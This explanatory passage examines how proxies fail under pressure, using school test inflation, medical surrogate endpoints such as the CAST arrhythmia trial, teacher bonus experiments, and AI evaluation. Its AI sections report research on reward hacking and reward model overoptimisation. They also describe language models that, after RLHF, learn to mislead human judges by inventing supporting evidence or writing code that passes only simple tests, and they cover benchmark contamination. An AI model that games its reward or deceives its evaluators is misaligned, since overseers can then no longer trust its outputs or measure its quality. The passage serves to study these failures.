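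In a 2016 study, David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. When a high school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils were later more likely to attend a four-year college and earned slightly more at age 25. When a school instead had a chance of a higher rating, it placed more of its low-scoring pupils in special education, which exempted them from the test, and those pupils later got less education and earned less. This is some of the most useful evidence on either side, because education and earnings are much closer to what people want from schools than another test score is.

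Richard Phelps, a critic of the research on score inflation, calls its evidence "less than abundant" in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. He points out that the 1991 study did not identify its district or tests, and he blames inflated scores on lax security rather than high stakes. The anonymity is a weakness, since nobody else can check the results. But lax security doesn't fit the 1991 results well, because pupils did just as well on the researchers' parallel form, which their teachers had not seen. The same pattern appeared in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago, where the tests were named.

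Real gains have generally been modest. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed programmes that rewarded or punished schools, teachers or pupils for test scores, and counted only results on low-stakes tests. Even the better programmes raised scores by only about 0.08 standard deviations on average, and several had no effect. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, an account of such a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports its advice to use these incentives with caution and evaluate them carefully. A government that looked only at its own high-stakes test could not tell whether a programme worked.

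### Other reasons why two tests might disagree

The equation at the start of this section assumes that both tests measure the same property. If a state test emphasises arithmetic and the national test emphasises geometry, a school that improves its arithmetic teaching will gain more on the state test, and the difference will look like inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider the simple comparison useful only when the two trends differ greatly. Kentucky's fourfold difference in mathematics is probably large enough to indicate inflation, but a ratio of 1.3 would not be. Koretz and Hamilton recommend finding out which skills improved and whether people think the score represents those skills.

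A state may also choose its own content deliberately. If Kentucky wanted its schools to teach what KIRIS covered, a gain on KIRIS was partly a success by the state's own standards, even if it didn't carry over to NAEP. This defence is weaker for basic reading, because the skill seems unlikely to differ so much between a state and the rest of the country.

The two tests may also cover different years and different pupils. For mathematics in Texas, Klein and colleagues had to compare NAEP results from 1992 to 1996 with TAAS results from 1994 to 1998. Texas also excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities, which would raise its average without anyone learning more. Low effort on NAEP matters less, because it doesn't affect the change in scores if it stays the same from year to year.

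Kentucky changed how it organised and governed its schools as well as how it tested pupils. If the changes in organisation and governance helped pupils read better, scores on both tests would rise, so the estimate of score inflation would still be sound. But nobody could tell how much of the real improvement came from the rewards. Separating the effect of the rewards from everything else requires giving them to a randomly chosen group of schools, as researchers in Kenya did with bonuses for teachers.

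## Controlled experiments that measure both the proxy and the property

In a randomised experiment, the experimenter assigns patients, schools or users to groups at random, changes the treatment or the pressure for only some groups, and measures both the proxy and the property in every group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from either the change or luck, and luck has less effect in a larger experiment. If the change raises the proxy by 10 points and the property by 3, it has added 7 points to the discrepancy ξ. An audit or a before-and-after comparison would give weaker evidence that the change caused those 7 points.

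These experiments are expensive because the experimenter has to measure the property, or something much closer to it than the proxy. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, where the property is often survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether three such drugs prevented sudden deaths.

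The researchers first gave the drugs openly and recorded each patient's heartbeat. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 1989, and that a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned each patient to the active drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient in the main trial.

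In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. By then, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
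|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the researchers also stopped that part early because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

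This is proxy failure in the strict sense, because the treatment improved the proxy and made the property worse. Extra beats do predict death, but they may do so because they are a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair the damage. The drugs also did some harm themselves, through a mechanism the researchers could not identify. No study of untreated patients, however large, could have revealed that harm. The trial covered patients with mild symptoms or none, so it doesn't show what the drugs do for people with more dangerous rhythms.

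### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that replaces a patient's real outcome in a medical trial. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that measuring something earlier in the disease can make a trial smaller, shorter and cheaper. A trial that measures how patients feel, function or survive needs many patients and a long follow-up.

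In the year the two drugs were stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for such proxies. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, called a surrogate valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, sets out Prentice's conditions with formulas for illness over time. In a simpler form, with Z for the treatment a patient receives, they are:

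- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(G | M) ≠ P(G).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: P(G | M, Z) = P(G | M).
- A treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the average risk of the outcome.

Extra heartbeats satisfy the first condition, which is why doctors trusted them, but they fail the second. The death rate more than doubled when the drugs suppressed the beats. If the drugs had affected survival only through the extra beats, patients with the same number of beats would have had the same risk of death whichever pill they took, and suppressing the beats should have lowered the death rate or left it unchanged.

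*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that the second condition isn't sufficient, although it is sometimes treated that way. The paper proves that the condition guarantees an effect on the surrogate whenever there is an effect on the outcome, but not the reverse. Suppose a patient's risk of death depends only on blood pressure, and is 20% if the pressure is high, 10% if it is normal and 20% if it is too low. Of 100 untreated patients, 40 have high pressure and 60 normal, so 14 die. A drug moves 20 patients from high to normal and another 20 from normal to too low. Now 20 have high pressure, 60 normal and 20 too low, and 14 still die. The drug has lowered blood pressure without reducing deaths, and the third condition is meant to exclude such cases.

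*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist published in 2024, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that the second condition requires a difference of exactly zero, which no trial can prove. A trial also has to record the true outcome to test the condition, and the result applies only to the treatment in that trial. Statisticians therefore often compare many trials to see whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. This comparison is more useful to a company with a new drug, although a drug that works in a new way may not follow the pattern.

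In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four diagrams of how a surrogate can fail. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces them.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the causal path of the disease | Paracetamol lowers a fever but leaves the infection alone |
| The disease has several causal paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | A pill lowers blood pressure in a patient whose main danger is a blood clot from an irregular heartbeat |
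| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Interferon gamma prevents infections without changing the expected blood marker |
| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease process | A heart drug suppresses extra beats but can also cause a fatal rhythm |

The interferon case shows that a bad surrogate can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because their white blood cells make too little superoxide, a chemical that kills bacteria. Doctors expected interferon gamma to raise superoxide production. In a trial published in 1991, production did not change measurably, so a shorter trial that measured only superoxide would have led doctors to reject the drug. But only 14 of 63 patients on interferon had a serious infection, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo.

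### Two surrogates for the same disease

In the Concorde trial of the HIV drug zidovudine, CD4 count was a poor surrogate for survival. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and people with fewer of them are closer to developing AIDS. The trial assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. The immediate group had about 30 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, and the difference lasted for up to three years. But three-year survival was 92% in the immediate group and 94% in the other, a difference well within chance.

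A later trial with 4,111 patients tested interleukin-2, which makes the body produce more CD4 cells. Adding it to standard HIV drugs raised counts by about 160 cells, far more than zidovudine had, but did not reduce serious infections or deaths. The extra cells may not have worked as well as ordinary ones.

Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, has been a much better proxy. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, one group took two older drugs and the other took the same drugs plus indinavir, a new type of drug. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus much more effectively, and 6% of patients taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on the older drugs alone. Analyses of several thousand patients across many trials found that larger falls in viral load were associated with slower disease progression. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)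 accepted this evidence and now approves HIV drugs mainly based on the share of patients whose viral load stays very low.

This success is probably because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Almost all of their benefit therefore comes from lowering viral load, which is what doctors measure. The same reasoning explains why hand-washing remains a good proxy under pressure. However, some HIV drugs weaken bones or damage kidneys, and a trial that recorded only viral load would miss these side effects.

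### Approving drugs on surrogates

For about 45% of the uses the FDA approved for new drugs from 2005 to 2012, the decisive trials measured only surrogates. Some of these surrogates, such as viral load, have strong support, but the law can require much less. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases when they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

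*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review, distinguishes biological validation, which establishes that a marker is associated with the disease, from regulatory validation, which requires trials showing that the treatment's effect on the marker captures its effect on patients. Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients before regulatory validation is complete. This may be sensible when patients are dying and have no alternative, provided that the confirming trial takes place.

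A 2024 study examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), although the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some of the remaining drugs may well help patients, but their makers had not shown it. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require a company to have the confirming trial under way before approval.

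The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows why a further trial matters when a drug is approved on a proxy. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to confirm that it did, so nobody knows whether it helps patients.

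### Teacher bonuses in Kenya

Experimenters can change rewards as well as drug treatments. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a programme that a charity ran for primary schools in rural Kenya in 1998 and 1999. They chose 50 of 100 schools at random to take part. Teachers in those schools could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school's scores on the district's exams were high or had greatly improved. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away, the charity assigned a low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

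The researchers recorded the rewarded scores and several things the prizes did not reward.

| Outcome | Effect of the bonuses |
|---|---|
| Scores on the rewarded exams | Higher, by about 0.14 standard deviations in the second year |
| Scores on the charity's own exams, which earned no prizes | No clear gain |
| Share of pupils taking the rewarded exams | Higher |
| Pupils dropping out of school | No change |
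| Teachers' attendance | No change |
| Homework | No change |
| Extra sessions to prepare for exams | More |
| Scores after the programme ended | Earlier gains disappeared |

Teachers were absent about 20% of the time before the programme, so they had plenty of room to improve by turning up more often. Instead they held more preparation sessions. The penalty for missing exams led more pupils to take them, but it did not achieve the charity's presumed goal of keeping more pupils in school.

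These results closely match the multitask model, and random assignment rules out most of the other explanations that remain possible in American studies of high-stakes tests. The unrewarded exam is also only a proxy for learning, and it could have missed a small real gain. The fact that the gains disappeared is stronger evidence, because pupils who had learned more should have kept at least part of their lead.

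A similar trial in India had better results. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly assigned primary schools in Andhra Pradesh to offer bonuses for pupils' progress in mathematics and language. After two years, scores had risen by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Scores also rose by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which earned no bonus. Pupils improved both on questions they could answer by rote and on questions that required understanding. Better tests may explain why the two trials had different results, but so may differences in the teachers, bonuses or schools. Because neither trial varied the test, we can't tell whether it made the difference. Governments therefore shouldn't assume that bonuses for scores must fail, or that a good result in one country will carry over to another.

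### A large model in the role of the judge

AI researchers can vary how strongly they optimize a proxy much more finely than a charity can. To train a chatbot on human preferences, many developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Researchers would need an enormous number of human judgements to track people's actual preferences throughout this process.

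Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The gold model's score was the property, and a smaller model's score was the proxy.

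They then optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n,

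KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0.

With both methods the gold score generally rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL and R for the gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

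The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it back. (The second formula breaks down near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, where the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. The gain falls to about 1.16 with 60,000 answers and would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. A developer who uses best-of-n with a decent reward model may therefore lose a little of the gain by sampling too many answers, but is unlikely to lose all of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results with 60,000.

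For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times d. Larger reward models had about the same α as smaller ones but a lower β. If α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a d of 2.7 to 4.5 and the best gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, so a better proxy allows more optimisation and gives a better result.

Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for departing from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

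Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional effect and β mainly to the extremal one. If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy, so its decline must have another cause. They suggest that heavily optimised answers no longer resemble the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

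### What later experiments confirmed and changed

That study used language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now of historical interest, but the pattern has persisted in newer models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a gap between proxy and property in a newer kind of training, where an AI judge marks each answer against a written list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score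 fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the peaks hardly changed, and stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better score than either late average. The method is most useful to a developer who can't afford the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, and so doesn't know when to stop.

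Another remedy is to collect new preferences as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that this would help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL, but the improvement slowed after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked best. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was safer, since chatbots that had learned to exploit the reward model seldom recovered fully.

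The main addition to the formulas concerns the amount of human feedback. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the possible gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, M here is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the KL is the smaller term, more optimisation can still help. Once it exceeds the other term, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain.

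Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The bound also doesn't imply that the gold score will decline. With an ideal reward model, excess optimisation would be useless but harmless, so the decline in real experiments reflects avoidable errors in the reward model.

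Other studies have found outcomes besides a rise and fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, and generated both the true reward and the proxy at random. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. An imperfect proxy therefore need not produce a decline, though this figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because the rewards were random.

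Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge's errors matter when they favour the answers that optimisation finds. A judge that marks every answer five points too high still picks the best one. In simulations described in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward eventually fell as the number of candidate answers grew, even though the proxy was wrong only about the highest-scoring answers. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% and there were at least about 50 candidates, a gentler form of selection gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top scorer.

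### Replacing the gold judge

The weakness in most of this work is that the gold judge is itself a model. Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models on the same architecture, and the gold model, which was trained on human labels, had errors of its own. Their experiment measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one but, as they acknowledge, not the gap between the labels and what people want.

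Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its score fall while the proxy rises, but a bias that changes with the chatbot's style could. If the gold judge marks down tidy, formulaic answers more than doctors would, it will exaggerate the decline. It could also understate the decline if the chatbot learns tricks that raise both judges' scores without improving its answers. Yang and colleagues found other signs of shortcuts, such as increasingly uniform answers, which make it less likely that the gold judge exaggerated the decline.

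When a task has known answers, researchers can check whether a model's answers got worse without using a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward and then tested on 320 new examples with correct labels. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

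In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the proxy, the correctness of answers, and human approval in the same experiment. They trained language models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from a model before or after training.

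| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. In the second row, the judges did worse than chance. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed harder ones. A gold model trained to imitate hurried human judges would have scored these results as an improvement. More time would probably have helped the judges, and the models were small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in today's chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that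 human approval can be a poor gold standard.

Direct evidence on human ratings under varying pressure is still limited. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They treated one person's rating or an AI judge's score as the proxy and the other people's average as the property. For weak optimisation, they prove that

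gain in human rating ≈ A√KL + B × KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and property times the standard deviation of the property. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, A is 0.71, and a KL of 0.1 gives a gain of about 0.22 before adding the second term.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the curve for the rest more accurately than a formula with A alone. A developer could use such a forecast before spending money on training. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 that results from just choosing the better of two answers. So it remains largely untested whether human ratings follow the gold models' curves under strong optimisation, and Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences to future work.

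### When members of the public use the chatbot

A chatbot can give correct answers that people fail to obtain or understand. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. For these users, the property that a test of a chatbot's medical ability stands for is whether they make better decisions.

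Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain short descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the chatbots.

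| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People given a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. They did worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. A developer who had tested the chatbots without users would have expected a large benefit.

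The conversations suggest several causes. Some participants left out important symptoms. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and participants did not reliably pick the right one. Bean and colleagues also had another AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, so a test with simulated users would also have overestimated how well real users do.

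Random assignment supports the comparison between people with and without chatbots. The comparison between chatbots alone and people using them is less controlled, because the chatbots alone received a complete description of the illness instead of a user's account of it. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might ask more questions.

All three chatbots date from the spring of 2024 and are well behind current systems. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but the study cannot show how their users would fare. A strong score on written cases would not show this either, since the older chatbots also scored well. Newer health tools do not always do well on written cases. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could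 have managed at home.

Google has since tried a more structured chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of one designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the experiment to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. Participants who had them were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

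This is evidence that design matters, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't be compared directly with the British one. Its outcomes are also closer to the approval that Wen and colleagues measured than to correct decisions. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before the appointment they were preparing for.

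## AI benchmarks repeated with new questions, graders or conditions

A person who has taken a test once is a slightly different subject the second time. Pupils remember questions and patients get better or worse. An AI model that nobody has retrained carries nothing over from its last test, so an evaluator can test exactly the same system again with one thing changed. The two scores are M₁ = G + ξ₁ and M₂ = G + ξ₂. As with the high-stakes and low-stakes school tests, the property G cancels out, and

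M₁ − M₂ = ξ₁ − ξ₂.

If a chatbot scores 90% on tidily worded medical questions but 81% when the same questions are written in patients' own rambling words, nine points of the first score depended on the tidy wording. The evaluator can learn this without knowing G, but the difference doesn't show which score is closer to G or reveal any error that the two tests share.

An evaluator repeating a benchmark can change the questions, the grader, the number of times the system must succeed, or the signs that it is being tested, but changing only one of these is hard.

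### A second set of ImageNet photographs

Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to test programs that sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on this test, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the "deep learning revolution". For years afterwards, researchers kept whatever changes raised accuracy on the same test photographs, so some of the progress could have been specific to those photographs.

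Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement from one model to a better one on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new test.

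The newest models' lead grew on the new photographs, which is strong evidence against the suspicion that researchers had been fitting their models to the old ones. If they had, the newest models would have been the most closely fitted, and their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

The researchers had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed crowd workers each candidate photograph with a category name, recorded the share who thought the two matched, and chose new photographs with shares similar to those of the old ones. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that this step was flawed because of another case of regression to the mean. With only a few workers per photograph, the share is a noisy measure. Suppose its reliability is 0.75, the old photographs have an average share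 of 80%, and the new candidates, taken from a messier pool, average 50%. An old photograph that 80% of workers accepted has an expected true share of 80%. A new one with the same result has an expected true share of 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 72.5%, so it is harder to recognise on average despite having the same measured share. After measuring again and correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

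The classifiers in these studies are long obsolete, but the finding that rebuilding the test caused most of an apparently large drop in scores is still useful to anyone who rebuilds a test today.

### New mathematics problems

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, a risk that hardly arose with ImageNet. The most direct way to look for it is to test models on new questions.

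GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, was a standard test of language models in the early 2020s. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old problems. The scores of the leading models of the time fell very little.

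That year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated new versions by changing names and numbers. Scores dropped when only the numbers changed. They dropped much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The larger drop isn't evidence of contamination, because a pupil who had never seen the problems might also be misled by the added sentence.

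Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, so evaluators don't have to write their own. MathArena, a project that tests models on competitions soon after they take place, reported in 2025 that several models did suspiciously well on problems from a 2024 American contest compared with problems from later contests. The best models still did well on the new problems.

School arithmetic is far too easy to distinguish between current systems, and memorised test questions can't explain what they now do in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Both problems had been open, so there was no answer to memorise. This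 shows that such systems can do new mathematics, but any particular score could still be inflated, since even a very capable model may have seen the answers to the test it takes.

### Are rankings enough?

Moritz Hardt, one of the computer scientists who modelled applicants' responses to an admissions rule, draws on results like those for ImageNet to explain why benchmarks have worked. The usual method, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt 2025) describes it, is to split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The standard complaints about this method, including Goodhart's law, imply that it should have failed long ago. Hardt argues that it has succeeded because benchmarks are used to rank models, and the order of the models can stay the same even when a rebuilt test changes a model's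 score by ten points.

In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt ran a much harder test of whether model rankings hold on new data. They built a data set as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, then trained the best-known model designs from ImageNet's history on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Models can keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores change, because a bias shared by every model cancels out of the comparison. This requires the bias to be roughly equal across models. In the ImageNet competitions, every team trained on the same pictures, so no team had an advantage from its training data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, which they rarely disclose, so the bias may differ between models.

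*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, examines the effect of training models on the kind of question a benchmark asks, whether or not they see the actual questions. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. But when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on that kind of question before the test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress in these comparisons therefore came from differences in how the models had been prepared.

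Equal practice makes sense for comparing methods of building models, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot. The hospital will use the chatbot as sold, so preparation that helps real patients ought to count. Outsiders also can't retrain most commercial models as they wish. And the hospital needs to know how safe a chatbot is as well as how it ranks, because the safest of ten may still be too dangerous to use.

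### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark released in 2023. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works. The repair must pass every test in both sets.

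Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500, which it released that August as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every important model.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

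| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that a correct repair need not have | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the report never mentioned | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a model fails if it fixes the bug with a function of any other name. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three.

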